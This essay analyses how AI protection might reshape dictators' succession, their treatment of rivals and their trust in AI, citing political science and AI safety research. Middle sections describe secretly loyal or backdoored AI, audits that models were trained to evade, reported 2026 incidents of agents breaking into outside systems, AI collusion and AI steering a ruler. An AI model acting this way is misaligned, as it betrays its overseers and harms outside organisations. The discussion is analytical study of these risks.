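Few modern dictators have a designated heir. Lee (2026) calculates in an undergraduate thesis, *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, that authoritarian regimes had formal successors about 21 per cent of the time between 1966 and 2023, and hereditary ones about 3 per cent of the time. This is surprising if heirs make dictators safer.

Several scholars think heirs make rulers safer. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein argued in 2017 that succession rules protect dictators from coups by making it harder for plotters to trust each other. In Lee's account of the argument, a member of the elite who betrays a plot can move up the line of succession. The heir also has a reason to defend the ruler against everyone else, and those further down the line have a reason to defend the ruler against the heir.

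Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, examined constitutional rules in African autocracies. Regimes that formally named the vice-president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. A vice-president controls money and jobs, which deters rivals from challenging the handover, whereas an heir without a power base does not deter them. Meng measures whether power changes hands peacefully, which matters more to the regime than to a ruler who wants to stay in power. Meng also argues that the right rule reduces coup threats against the incumbent, but the influence that helps a vice-president inherit power could also help him take it early.

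Lee argues that naming an heir usually makes a dictator less safe, because the people passed over may strike before the heir becomes too strong for them. One of his cases is Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, in November 2017. Many people took this as clearing the way for Mugabe's wife, Grace, to succeed him. The army took control about a week later, and Mnangagwa became president.

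Lee's claim rests on a game-theoretic model and a few cases, so it does not overturn the statistical findings, but it helps explain why the European evidence may not apply to a modern dictator. Under primogeniture, the king's first son became heir by birth, so no courtier was passed over for the position. A dictator who chooses his heir disappoints everyone else who hoped to be chosen, and they can keep fighting over the position because he can change his mind.

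These studies all measure objective security or the stability of the regime. None of them shows that kings with young sons worried less.

### When a ruler kills his rivals

*The Killing Game* (2015), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler's choice between executing a defeated rival and sparing him. A rival who is spared can challenge the ruler again. Executing him gives the ruler a period of quiet but also a reputation as a killer, so anyone who later defeats the ruler may be too frightened to let him live. Egorov and Sonin find that the incentive to kill is much stronger in dynasties than in dictatorships without hereditary rule. A prince also can't give up his claim to the throne the way a general can resign his command.

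In the model, a ruler shows mercy because he expects that he may lose power one day. AI protection weakens that reason. For example, a ruler might rate his own death as a loss of 100 and exile as a loss of 50, and expect that if he is overthrown, he will be exiled if he spared his rival and killed if he did not. Before he has AI, his chance of overthrow is 10 per cent if the rival is alive and 6 per cent if the rival is dead. His expected loss is 5 if he spares the rival and 6 if he kills him, so the ruler spares him.

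Now suppose AI has removed nearly every other danger, and the chance of overthrow is 1 per cent with the rival alive and 0.1 per cent without him. The ruler's loss is 0.5 if he spares the rival and 0.1 if he kills him. The ruler is ten times safer than before, but killing the rival has become the better choice because the rival now accounts for almost all the remaining danger.

He might still not bother, because the whole benefit of the murder is now 0.4 on a scale where his own death counts as 100. A little family affection or a mild dislike of bloodshed could outweigh that, depending on how dangerous he believes the rival to be. He might also have less drastic options, such as having the AI watch the rival for the rest of his life.

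### The Kim family

Kim Jong Un inherited North Korea from his father in December 2011. Two years later the state announced that it had executed Kim's uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, whom outsiders often described as the country's second most powerful man. A military tribunal had convicted him of treason. The state news agency said he had confessed to planning a coup, and also accused him of building his own following and selling off resources cheaply.

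The execution and the official charges are on record, but nobody outside the regime can check the confession, and its leaders may have had a motive other than stopping a plot. South Korea's intelligence chief told legislators that the purge grew out of a dispute over business interests, especially the coal trade. Such a dispute is hard to separate from a struggle for power, since a man who controls a large part of the country's exports can buy supporters.

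In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, Kim Jong Un's older half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. The women said men had hired them for what they thought was a television prank. The United States government concluded that North Korea was responsible, which North Korea denied. South Korea's intelligence service told legislators that Kim Jong Un had wanted his half-brother dead since taking power, and that Kim Jong Nam had written to him in 2012 begging for his life.

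No written order from Kim is public, and his motive is an inference, though a reasonable one. Kim Jong Nam lived abroad and commanded no troops, but he was their father's eldest son and had criticised hereditary succession. China or another foreign power could have put him forward as a replacement. Egorov and Sonin's model suggests that a dynastic ruler would kill such a man, but one case that fits does not confirm it.

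### The Saudi royal family

In June 2017 King Salman of Saudi Arabia, who was 81, replaced his nephew Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince with his own son, Mohammed bin Salman, who was 31. That November the authorities detained princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The detainees included Prince Miteb, a son of the previous king, who lost his command of the National Guard the same day. The government described the arrests as a campaign against corruption and said it had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements.

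In March 2020 the authorities detained Mohammed bin Nayef again, together with Prince Ahmed, the king's brother. News organisations, citing unnamed sources, reported that they were accused of treason. The government did not publish evidence of a plot.

The detentions, Miteb's dismissal and the official explanation for the 2017 arrests are well documented. The claim that the crown prince wanted to remove rivals is inferred from whom the authorities detained and what happened to their positions. Miteb commanded an armed force outside the crown prince's control, and both men detained in 2020 were plausible alternative kings. But the state also wanted money, some of the detainees may well have been corrupt, and the evidence doesn't show how frightened the crown prince was.

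His own conduct towards his father fits Tullock's argument. He was fifty years younger than the king and could wait to inherit, so his most likely rivals were uncles and cousins.

Miteb's National Guard would not make him dangerous if AI did the fighting. Kim Jong Nam was a threat only because of his birth, and he would remain one if the state's succession rules, or the AI's, took descent into account. A ruler could write rules that ignored descent, but he would still have to decide what happens to command of the AI when he dies.

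### Three rules for the ruler's death

The ruler could have the AI obey a named heir, obey nobody until a council has chosen someone, or go on ruling by itself.

| What the AI does when the ruler dies | Who gains from his death | Whom he must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a named heir | The heir and the heir's allies | The heir, and whoever confirms the death |
| Obeys nobody until a council chooses | Members who expect to win the vote or be paid for theirs | Enough of the council to prevent a majority from plotting |
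| Rules by itself | No human gains command, but people he threatens may gain safety | The AI, and the people who write and test its instructions |

If command of the AI passed automatically to a named heir, murder would tempt the heir more than it used to. A prince who poisoned the king still had to persuade soldiers and officials to accept him, but this heir would need only the ruler's death. Everyone else would gain less from killing the ruler, because they would face the same AI under a new master.

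The ruler would also have some defences that no king had. In Meng's account, heirs need a power base to defeat rivals, but an AI could install someone who had no supporters, so the ruler could deny his heir money, staff and any role in government. The heir would not have to be competent either. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that nobles often resisted primogeniture because it could give them a child or a fool to lead them in war. With AI to fight and govern, a ruler could safely name a baby. Someone would have to give orders until the child grew up, though, and that regent might seize power. Richard III of England was protector to his 12-year-old nephew Edward V when he took the throne in 1483.

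Keeping the heir's identity secret might work better than announcing it. The Yongzheng Emperor of China, who came to power in 1722 after a bitter contest among brothers, wrote his heir's name in a sealed document and had it placed behind a plaque in the palace. An AI could keep such a secret and let the ruler change the name as often as every day. A man who thinks he has a one in five chance of being the heir has much less to gain from murdering the ruler than one who is sure of it, though the five candidates might conspire to kill the ruler and share the inheritance.

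The ruler could also order the AI to investigate his death and disinherit anyone who had caused it. This would deter the heir if the AI was good at detecting murder. But it would also give the person next in line after the heir a reason to kill the ruler and frame the heir.

If a council must choose the successor, nobody can be sure of inheriting. Elected kings had no crown prince to fear, but nobles still overthrew almost half of them, partly because everyone expected a fight over the succession. An AI that kept the peace until the council voted could remove that fear, and with it a reason to move against the ruler early.

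An orderly vote would also give the council less to lose from the ruler's death. Supporters who expect chaos after him have a good reason to keep him alive, but if the AI guarantees that they will keep their houses, salaries and lives, a majority may prefer someone else. He could require a unanimous vote, which would make a plot harder to organise, but one stubborn member could then leave the state without a ruler indefinitely. Somebody would have to tell the AI what it may do until a successor is chosen. If it may respond to an invasion, for example, it needs instructions on what counts as one.

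80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that AI could solve a dictatorship's succession problem, because a system in charge of the army and police could pursue a dictator's goals long after his death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how such a system might keep to those goals. Digital error correction could keep the record of the ruler's values free of mistakes. When a new kind of problem came up, the regime could ask a fresh copy of the original AI, whose values had had no chance to drift, what it would decide.

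No heir or council member would gain command under this rule, so it deals with the crown-prince problem better than the others. People might still kill the ruler out of hatred, or because he was about to arrest them and his standing instructions did not mention them. Officials who expect the AI to apply published rules may also prefer it to a ruler who often changes his mind, which would give them a reason to kill him. The ruler could leave orders to punish his killers, but this might not deter assassins who already expect to die.

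He would also have to trust the AI with everything he cares about after his death, including his family, when he could no longer correct it. If he wanted his own judgement to continue, he might leave command to an emulation of his brain, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think engineers could plausibly create soon after AGI. But if the emulation ran during his lifetime, it would be a potential rival, like a crown prince, with his knowledge and appetite for power.

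### Who decides that the ruler is unfit?

A ruler's incapacity is harder to verify than his death. He may have a stroke, develop dementia or lie unconscious for a month, and the AI needs a rule for when to stop taking his orders. Whoever can certify that he is unfit can depose him without violence.

Ben Ali took power in Tunisia this way in November 1987. He was prime minister under the 84-year-old Habib Bourguiba, and the constitution made the prime minister the president's successor. Ben Ali got a group of doctors to state that Bourguiba could no longer carry out his duties, then announced on the radio that he was taking over. The move worked partly because Bourguiba's health really was poor. If the named heir or the heir's doctors can certify incapacity, the crown-prince problem returns, because the heir can take power without killing the ruler.

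The United States constitution separates these powers to some extent. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, but if he objects, he gets his powers back unless two-thirds of both houses of Congress vote against him. That procedure depends on a legislature that the president does not control. An AI-protected ruler could create an independent panel of doctors, but if the panel can stop the AI from obeying him, he has to fear its members too. If he can dismiss the panel at will, it is of no use once he has lost his judgement, because he may dismiss it for a correct diagnosis.

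The AI could itself decide whether the ruler was still fit to command it. It could test his memory every week, compare his orders with his past behaviour and scan his brain. He would have to set the standard while he was well, forbid the AI to let him change it later on a whim, and accept that it might one day refuse his orders. Some forms of dementia cause delusions of persecution, so by the time the AI refused, he might be certain that his enemies had altered it.

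Even a brief transfer of command is risky for the ruler. President George W. Bush handed his powers to Dick Cheney for about two hours in 2002 while he was sedated for a colonoscopy. Someone who commanded the AI for two hours could make it obey him permanently. The ruler should therefore give a temporary commander only limited powers, such as defending the country, and no authority to retrain the AI or change whose orders it follows. He could also refuse all sedation, but medical procedures would then be painful as he aged.

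### Would life extension remove the problem?

If medicine could stop ageing, the ruler might not need an heir, and AI that speeds up medical research might eventually make this possible. Rulers have tried to live longer before. 80,000 Hours mentions Chinese emperors who took elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained lead, and Kim Il Sung, who received transfusions of young people's blood.

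*AGI and Lock-in* reports an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. This suggests that ageing does little to limit how long dictators rule, because most lose power before they grow old.

The estimate describes dictators guarded by humans, so it can't be applied to one guarded by AI. Curing old age would add far more to a dictator's reign if coups were rare. For example, a dictator with an 8 per cent chance of being overthrown each year and a 4 per cent chance of dying of old age would last eight or nine years on average. Without ageing he would last about twelve and a half, roughly four years longer. If AI guards cut the yearly chance of overthrow to half of one per cent, he would last about 22 years with ageing and 200 without it.

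Even for past dictators, an average can hide the most important cases. A commenter on *Forever Leaders*, an online discussion of immortal dictators, points out that a cure for ageing would not have helped Bachir Gemayel of Lebanon, whose enemies assassinated him within weeks of his election, but would probably have helped Stalin.

A longer life would also undermine the heir's reason for patience. Tullock's young son is a safe choice of heir because he can expect to outlive his father, but that is little reason to wait if the wait lasts centuries. If the ruler has 500 years left instead of 20, an heir who is 22 years younger gains by trying to seize power whenever the chance of success is above about 4 per cent.

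The ruler's own attitude might not soften either. *Last step to the throne* models a ruler who gradually becomes less tolerant of his successor's growing power, but has less reason to replace him as death approaches. Conflict is therefore most likely in the middle of their relationship. A ruler who did not age might stay in that middle period for a very long time.

He could try to avoid all this by naming no heir, but a fall, a fire or an assassin could still kill him. If his risk of a fatal accident were only one in a thousand each year, he would have about a 39 per cent chance of dying in one within 500 years. The AI would then immediately need instructions on whom to obey.

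## Whether a ruler could know that the AI is loyal

A ruler's plans for his own protection, and for what happens after his death, are only as good as the AI's obedience. The AI's own assurances prove nothing, so he needs other evidence, and what he should look for depends on which of four things he fears:

- Someone who built or trained the AI may have given it a secret loyalty to himself, to one of the ruler's lieutenants or to a foreign state.
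- Someone may steal command access.
- The AI may have developed aims of its own.
- The AI may steer the ruler through its advice, so that he gives the orders it prefers and believes they were his own idea.

Evidence that settles one of these fears may be useless for another. For example, an AI that is perfectly loyal to whoever holds command access will serve someone who steals that access as well as it served the ruler.

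### A loyalty that someone has hidden

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary of a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign enemy could also be responsible. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers tampering with AI more generally, adds that terrorists and misaligned AI systems might also do it. It rates insiders as especially capable because they know the system and have legitimate access to it.

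*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes narrow loyalties, where an AI takes one fixed action when it meets a particular signal, from broad ones, where an AI constantly looks for ways to help its hidden master and chooses its own methods. A ruler would probably find a narrow loyalty harder to notice, since the AI might do nothing suspicious for twenty years. An AI with a broad loyalty would be more useful to a plotter, but it would act more often and leave more traces.

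Davidson and colleagues describe how a secret loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next. An executive first replaces his company's engineers with AI systems that openly obey him. He then orders them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and no human employee is left to notice. Each model helps build its successor and gives it the same loyalty, until the company supplies AI to the army. Even if the army inspects the product carefully, the secretly loyal AI systems that built it will have had ample opportunity to prepare it for inspection.

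To know that the AI guarding his palace is loyal, a ruler would have to examine the AI itself and also find out which AI systems helped to build it, which systems helped to build those, and who could give them orders at the time. His engineers might not be able to tell him. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents already write more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds to its systems. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them.

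A ruler who had come to power through an AI's secret loyalty would have a particular reason to worry. He would know that an AI can be made secretly loyal to someone, and the people who did this for him would still know how to do it.

An AI can also favour someone without anyone having planned it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, the model turned out to be looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. This behaviour is much less serious than staging a coup for Musk, but a ruler who found something similar in his own AI would have trouble telling whether it was deliberate.

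Nobody has yet shown that an AI can be given the kind of secret loyalty a coup would need. Davidson and colleagues thought in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent AI system unnoticed, and they expect detection methods to improve along with concealment methods. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that investigators have an advantage because they can look for signs that the AI treats a particular person or organisation as special, whereas an AI with strange aims of its own could want almost anything. A suspicious ruler could easily list names to test, but he could never be sure the list was complete, because the beneficiary might be a junior engineer he had never heard of.

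### Theft of command access

Someone might take control of the AI without altering it, by stealing or copying whatever it uses to recognise its master, such as a code, a device, a face or a voice. Davidson and colleagues also consider a case where a group with far better hacking abilities than anyone else takes over some of the army's AI systems and disables others. The group might not need to control most of the systems, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

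This danger most resembles ordinary security problems, and the ruler could reduce it with ordinary methods. For example, he could split the master key into five parts, hide them in different places, and have the AI accept any three. If each part has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get at least three in the same year is about one in 13,000. The ruler could also lose two parts without being locked out.

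However, the calculation no longer holds if one trusted adviser knows all the hiding places. The arrangement might also improve the ruler's safety more than his peace of mind, because he would lose at least one part to thieves about once every ten years, and each loss would show him that someone was trying to collect the parts.

The ruler also has no simple way to check that nobody else has access. If the AI obeys his order, he learns that he is still in command, but not that he is the only one. A patient thief would copy the key, change nothing and wait. If the AI kept a record of everyone who uses it, that would catch a careless intruder, but an intruder with full command access could order the AI to leave him out of the record.

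### Aims that nobody intended

Companies that build the strongest AI admit they cannot yet reliably control its aims. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

Several incidents in 2026 support his view. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pistillo and colleagues include this in a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. They say the incidents involved all the leading AI companies and were serious but possible to contain.

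Anthropic has published a detailed assessment of four incidents in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real outside organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. Each time, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it access. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuit of their task, and in some cases had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away strong evidence that their targets were real.

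Three details of this assessment would especially worry a nervous ruler. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company at first explained the attacks by saying that Claude believed it was in a simulation, and later regretted relying so heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs. Some new monitors that Anthropic tested on the records of the worst incident also missed it, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

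However, Anthropic found no sign that the models in these incidents had aims beyond their assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. In a reconstruction of the worst case, the model responsible took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A ruler might reasonably conclude that his AI was more likely to be overzealous than disloyal. An overzealous AI could still harm him. For example, if ordered to keep him alive at any cost, it might never let him leave his bunker.

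Treachery would be harder to study than recklessness, because an AI that planned to betray the ruler would act exactly like a loyal one until it expected to succeed. Years of good service would therefore reassure him only if the AI had believed at some point that it could safely betray him. A human bodyguard gets such a chance whenever his master falls asleep. The ruler could stage similar opportunities for the AI, but he would learn something from them only if the AI could not tell that they were staged.

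### An AI that steers the ruler

In the *Noema* interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictators should be terrified of AI. He notes that no Roman emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An AI serving a dictator would be a subordinate far more powerful than he is. It could control the state just by controlling him, because he holds all the power. Harari adds that autocrats tend to be extremely paranoid, and that courtiers have always known how to exploit this.

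He contrasts this with democracy in *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news outlet Spotmedia. An AI that learned to manipulate the president of the United States might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. If an AI had an 80 per cent chance of persuading any one person and needed to persuade five people separately, it would have about a 33 per cent chance of persuading them all.

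Sejanus, who commanded the emperor Tiberius's guard, is a good example of what Harari means. After Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri, Sejanus controlled much of what he heard about Rome. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia eventually got a letter to Tiberius that bypassed Sejanus and accused him of conspiracy, and Tiberius had him executed. A ruler whose AI read all his letters, screened his visitors and wrote his briefings might have no way to receive such a warning.

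Harari is surely right that it is easier to capture a state by manipulating one person than by manipulating many. Guaranteeing a ruler's power with AI makes this danger worse, because it removes the generals and officials who might have refused a disastrous order. Harari offers less support for his claim that the one person would be easy to manipulate. Pistillo and colleagues mention a recent trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That figure is high, but we can't tell from it how many of them would have chosen the same option anyway, and people in an experiment have less reason to be careful than a ruler who could lose power. Extreme suspicion could also protect a ruler if it led him to reject the AI's advice, though an AI that knew this could recommend the opposite of what it was trying to bring about.

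This fear is unusual because feeling safe does not relieve it. A ruler who had lost control to his adviser would probably still feel well informed and secure, because a competent manipulator would make sure he did. A ruler who has read Harari may therefore start to distrust his own peace of mind.

A ruler could at least test how alert he is. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies deliberately slip flawed proposals from AI agents to the people who approve important decisions, and count how many they reject. If a ruler took such a test and approved nine bad proposals out of ten, he would know that he was approving whatever the AI gave him. But the test would measure his judgement, not the AI's loyalty, and whoever wrote the flawed proposals could use it as an excuse for giving him bad advice.

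### What auditors can find today

Researchers test methods for finding hidden objectives by planting one in a model and asking other people, or other AI systems, to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early exercise like this in 2025. One side trained a model to have a hidden objective, and the other side, with varying amounts of access to the model, investigated it without knowing what the objective was. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that examined the model's internal workings could recover the objective, while questioning it directly never worked under realistic conditions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes the success of direct questioning as mixed.

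Lamerton and Roger did a similar experiment with models that secretly favoured a particular politician. Auditors who could only talk to a model missed the loyalty when they didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when they did.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, which included secret loyalty to a country, excessive deference to users and opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model many times and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation and 58 per cent of the time with the best of the extra tools, which used another AI to generate a wide variety of prompts.

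The improvement came mostly from models trained on descriptions of their hidden behaviour. It largely disappeared for models trained on examples of the behaviour and then given the stronger training against confession. Tools for examining the models' internals, which seemed promising in the 2025 exercise, did worse here than the best methods of questioning.

These figures may understate what a determined ruler could achieve, because the investigator was a fairly small AI model working alone, and the ruler could use a much better one together with human experts. They may also overstate it, because ten guesses is generous and the target models were far less capable than an AI that could run a state. The figures don't measure how often the investigator would have accused an innocent model, because all 56 models had something to find.

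A clean audit should only partly reassure a ruler. He might start by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that his AI has a secret loyalty. He then runs an audit that would detect such a loyalty 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, he should lower his estimate to about 4.5 per cent. Many people would not get into a car with that chance of a fatal crash. Five clean audits would reduce the chance to about one in 700 if each had an independent chance of catching the loyalty, but an AI with a loyalty that the method cannot detect would pass all five.

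Audits do better when the AI doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human auditor and an automated assistant examine a set of models. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. The auditors caught all three and cleared two harmless ones. So a ruler could probably rule out open hostility, but the plotters he fears most would try to hide.

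In other tests, researchers put a model in a tempting situation and watch what it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they can sabotage safety research. UK AISI found no sabotage by three of Anthropic's models. It also found that models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks in its simulation from real ones, but could still recognise some of the scenarios that tested safety, which are the ones that have to be convincing. Pistillo and colleagues warn that models are getting better at noticing tests and changing their behaviour in response, and that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

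### Why a dominant ruler would have an easier task

The record of today's companies may be a poor guide to what a ruler could achieve, because the companies are competing with each other. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude spends about 80 per cent of the time in its working sessions at Anthropic waiting for a human to respond. Competition puts pressure on a company to remove those humans, but a ruler without competitors could let the AI wait.

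In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give several reasons to think that a world ruler could make an AI trustworthy. They suspect that people could find an adequate way to give AI the aims they intend with enough time and effort. The ruler could wait until his scientists had done this before relying on AI for anything important. He also wouldn't need the most powerful AI possible, since the argument for stable institutions requires only systems of roughly human ability, which should be easier to understand and test.

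An AI could also be easier to examine than any human guard. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that its makers could put it through huge numbers of simulated emergencies, and perhaps design it so that they could read its thoughts. It need not have the desires for survival, status and sex that distract human servants. They describe several ways to stop its values from shifting later:

- The regime could return AI systems to a thoroughly tested state after short tasks.
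- Systems that needed long memories could work under the supervision of other AI systems, which had seen less and so had had less chance to change, and which could block any catastrophic action.
- Many systems with slightly different backgrounds could judge an important question independently and take a majority vote.
- If some kinds of information made the AI behave unpredictably, the regime could keep that information away from it, and in the extreme case could halt philosophy or even technological progress.

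They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate changes in its values from within, if it wanted to.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the incidents of 2026 prove no ruler could ever trust an AI. But it assumes the ruler has time, and he may have had none while he was taking power. If he used hastily built AI to defeat his rivals, that AI may then design the tests and train its successors. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle, in which each generation passes its faults to a more capable one. The ruler would have to rebuild his AI from an earlier, simpler version that he had more reason to trust, while relying on the doubtful one for protection.

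A national ruler is worse off because he cannot safely wait or settle for weaker AI while his neighbours develop theirs. But even a world ruler who limits himself to AI he can understand will have less of the wealth and good advice that were supposed to make him kind, and he may have to wait longer for medicine that could extend his life.

A ruler would also find it harder than an institution with fixed values to notice a shift in his AI's loyalty, because his own wishes change. An institution can compare its AI's behaviour with a permanent record of those values. If a ruler's AI starts treating his brother more generously than it did five years ago, its supervisors have to decide whether its loyalties have shifted or the ruler has forgiven his brother. They could ask him, but his answer would be little help if the AI had talked him into forgiving his brother.

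### What each safeguard makes the ruler trust instead

Every safeguard moves the ruler's trust from the AI to something else.

| Safeguard | What it could catch or prevent | What the ruler must trust instead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated emergencies | An AI that would betray him if it saw a chance | That the AI cannot tell a test from reality |
| Examining the AI's internal workings | Hidden aims and loyalties | The tools, and whoever interprets their results |
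| Frequent returns to a tested copy | Gradual changes in its values | The tested copy, and whoever stores it |
| Majority votes among AI systems | Random errors | That the systems do not share a fault |
| Supervision by other AI systems | Harmful actions by one system | The supervisors, and whoever built them |
| AI from several suppliers | A loyalty planted by one supplier | That the suppliers will not work together |
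| Human overseers | Tampering that AI systems miss or conceal | The overseers |
| Weaker AI | Deception too clever to detect | That nobody else has stronger AI |

A majority vote among AI systems helps a ruler only to the extent that the systems fail independently. If nine systems each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving an order, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will wrongly approve it only about once in 30,000 times. If all nine are copies of a model with the same secret loyalty, they will vote together whenever that loyalty matters, and the vote will add only an appearance of agreement. Returning the AI to a tested copy has the same weakness, because it removes anything the AI has picked up since the test but restores any secret loyalty that was there from the beginning.

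A ruler can combine several imperfect checks on an AI's loyalty, so he doesn't need any single check to be perfect or an endless chain of checkers to check each other. If three methods each miss half of all disloyal AI systems, and their misses are independent, only one disloyal system in eight gets past all three. Ten such methods would let through about one in a thousand.

Methods that fail separately are hard to find. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with access to an AI's training could also compromise the system that monitors it, and recommends that governments get their testing tools from a different source than the AI they are testing. A ruler could do this while several independent companies still existed. But he might well close them down or merge them into one state laboratory to stop anyone else from building a rival AI, and he would then lose the best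 source of independent checks.

### How fear can defeat itself

Many safeguards that researchers recommend would make a ruler less secure. To stop anyone from seizing power with AI, Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, companies to share their strongest systems with several independent groups, and no single person to be able to direct enough military AI for a coup. These safeguards work by giving other people the means to resist, so a ruler who adopted them to protect himself from a disloyal AI would also give those people power over him.

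Human overseers who can switch the AI off or block changes to it raise this problem most directly. The ruler could allow them only to report concerns and keep the power to act for himself. Even then, they could do him great harm by lying. A plotter who could not defeat the AI might bring the ruler convincing but false evidence that it was secretly loyal to someone else, and frighten him into switching it off just as the plotter's friends were ready to storm the palace. This would be more likely to work on a ruler who already worried about his AI.

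A ruler might prefer to have one AI guard him against another, but this brings back the guardianship dilemma. If one AI is much weaker than the other, it offers little protection. If they are equally strong, he has two possible traitors, and a fight between them could destroy much of what he rules. It would be safer to give the second AI no weapons and let it only observe and report, but he would still have to decide which AI to believe if they accused each other.

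Two AI systems might also cooperate against him. OpenAI's agents collaborated with each other in the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody had set them to guard against one another, so this is only weak evidence of how AI guards and AI watchmen would behave. Having different teams build the two systems from different data should make them less likely to cooperate, but two teams of engineers would then have the skill to plant a secret loyalty.

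A ruler who doubts his AI can't assume that retraining will make it loyal, though this is the most tempting remedy because it seems to need nobody's cooperation. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research in which hidden behaviours survived training meant to make a model safe, and Lamerton and Roger mention a finding that such training can hide a flaw instead of removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their models not to confess. A ruler could do the same by accident if he kept retraining his AI until it passed his tests.

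Retraining could also make a loyal AI less loyal. Anthropic reported encouraging results in August 2026 from using AI to correct faults in models' behaviour, but it had not tested whether the corrections lasted after extensive further training on other tasks. Each round of training also gives an engineer a chance to tamper with the AI. Suppose every round carries a 1 per cent risk that the AI comes out disloyal, through error or treachery. A ruler who retrained it once a year would face about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in ten years. A more anxious ruler who retrained it every month would face about a 70 per cent chance over the same period.

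A ruler could reduce the risk of retraining his AI by testing each new version before putting it in charge, and by keeping the old one in case the new one failed. A calm ruler would compare the danger of retraining with the danger of leaving the AI alone, and would often leave it alone. This would be hard for a ruler who could not stand even a small doubt. Each round of training would replace an AI that had served him safely so far with one that had not yet served him, which would give him a new reason to worry and perhaps to order another round.

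## Whether firm control made past rulers less suspicious

Some dictators became much safer than when they took power. If suspicion normally fades as control grows firmer, theirs should have faded.

### Contested and established autocrats

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik calls the few dictators whose allies can no longer credibly threaten them "established". The rest are "contested", and fear of a coup limits how much power they take from their allies.

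Svolik's reasoning implies that the average risk of a coup falls with years in office, because contested autocrats tend to lose power early and the survivors are more often established. But a falling average doesn't show that any particular ruler became safer. Suppose 100 dictators take power, half with a 20 per cent risk of a coup each year and half with a 2 per cent risk. The average risk in the first year is 11 per cent. After ten years, about five of the first group and 41 of the second are left, and the average risk has dropped to about 4 per cent, although each ruler's own risk has stayed the same.

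A dictator in his fifteenth year may therefore have been strong from the beginning. Rulers who started out among near-equals and gradually made themselves dominant are more useful cases, because the real danger they faced fell substantially and they had the chance to notice.

### When dictators purge

One sign of a ruler's suspicion is how often he purges his own elite. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) questions many scholars' assumption that dictators do this when the risk of a coup is high, because the victims can usually see a purge coming and may strike first. In 1999 Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

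Sudduth models the problem as a game in two periods. Write *p* for the elite's chance of carrying out a successful coup today, and *q* for its chance later if the ruler leaves it alone. In the first period he chooses the size of a purge, *e*, which takes time to work because dismissed officers keep their friends in the army for a while. The purge reduces the elite's later chance to:

*q* / (1 + *e*)

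The elite rebels at once if its chance today is better than its chance after the purge. It therefore puts up with any purge no larger than:

*e* = *q* / *p* − 1

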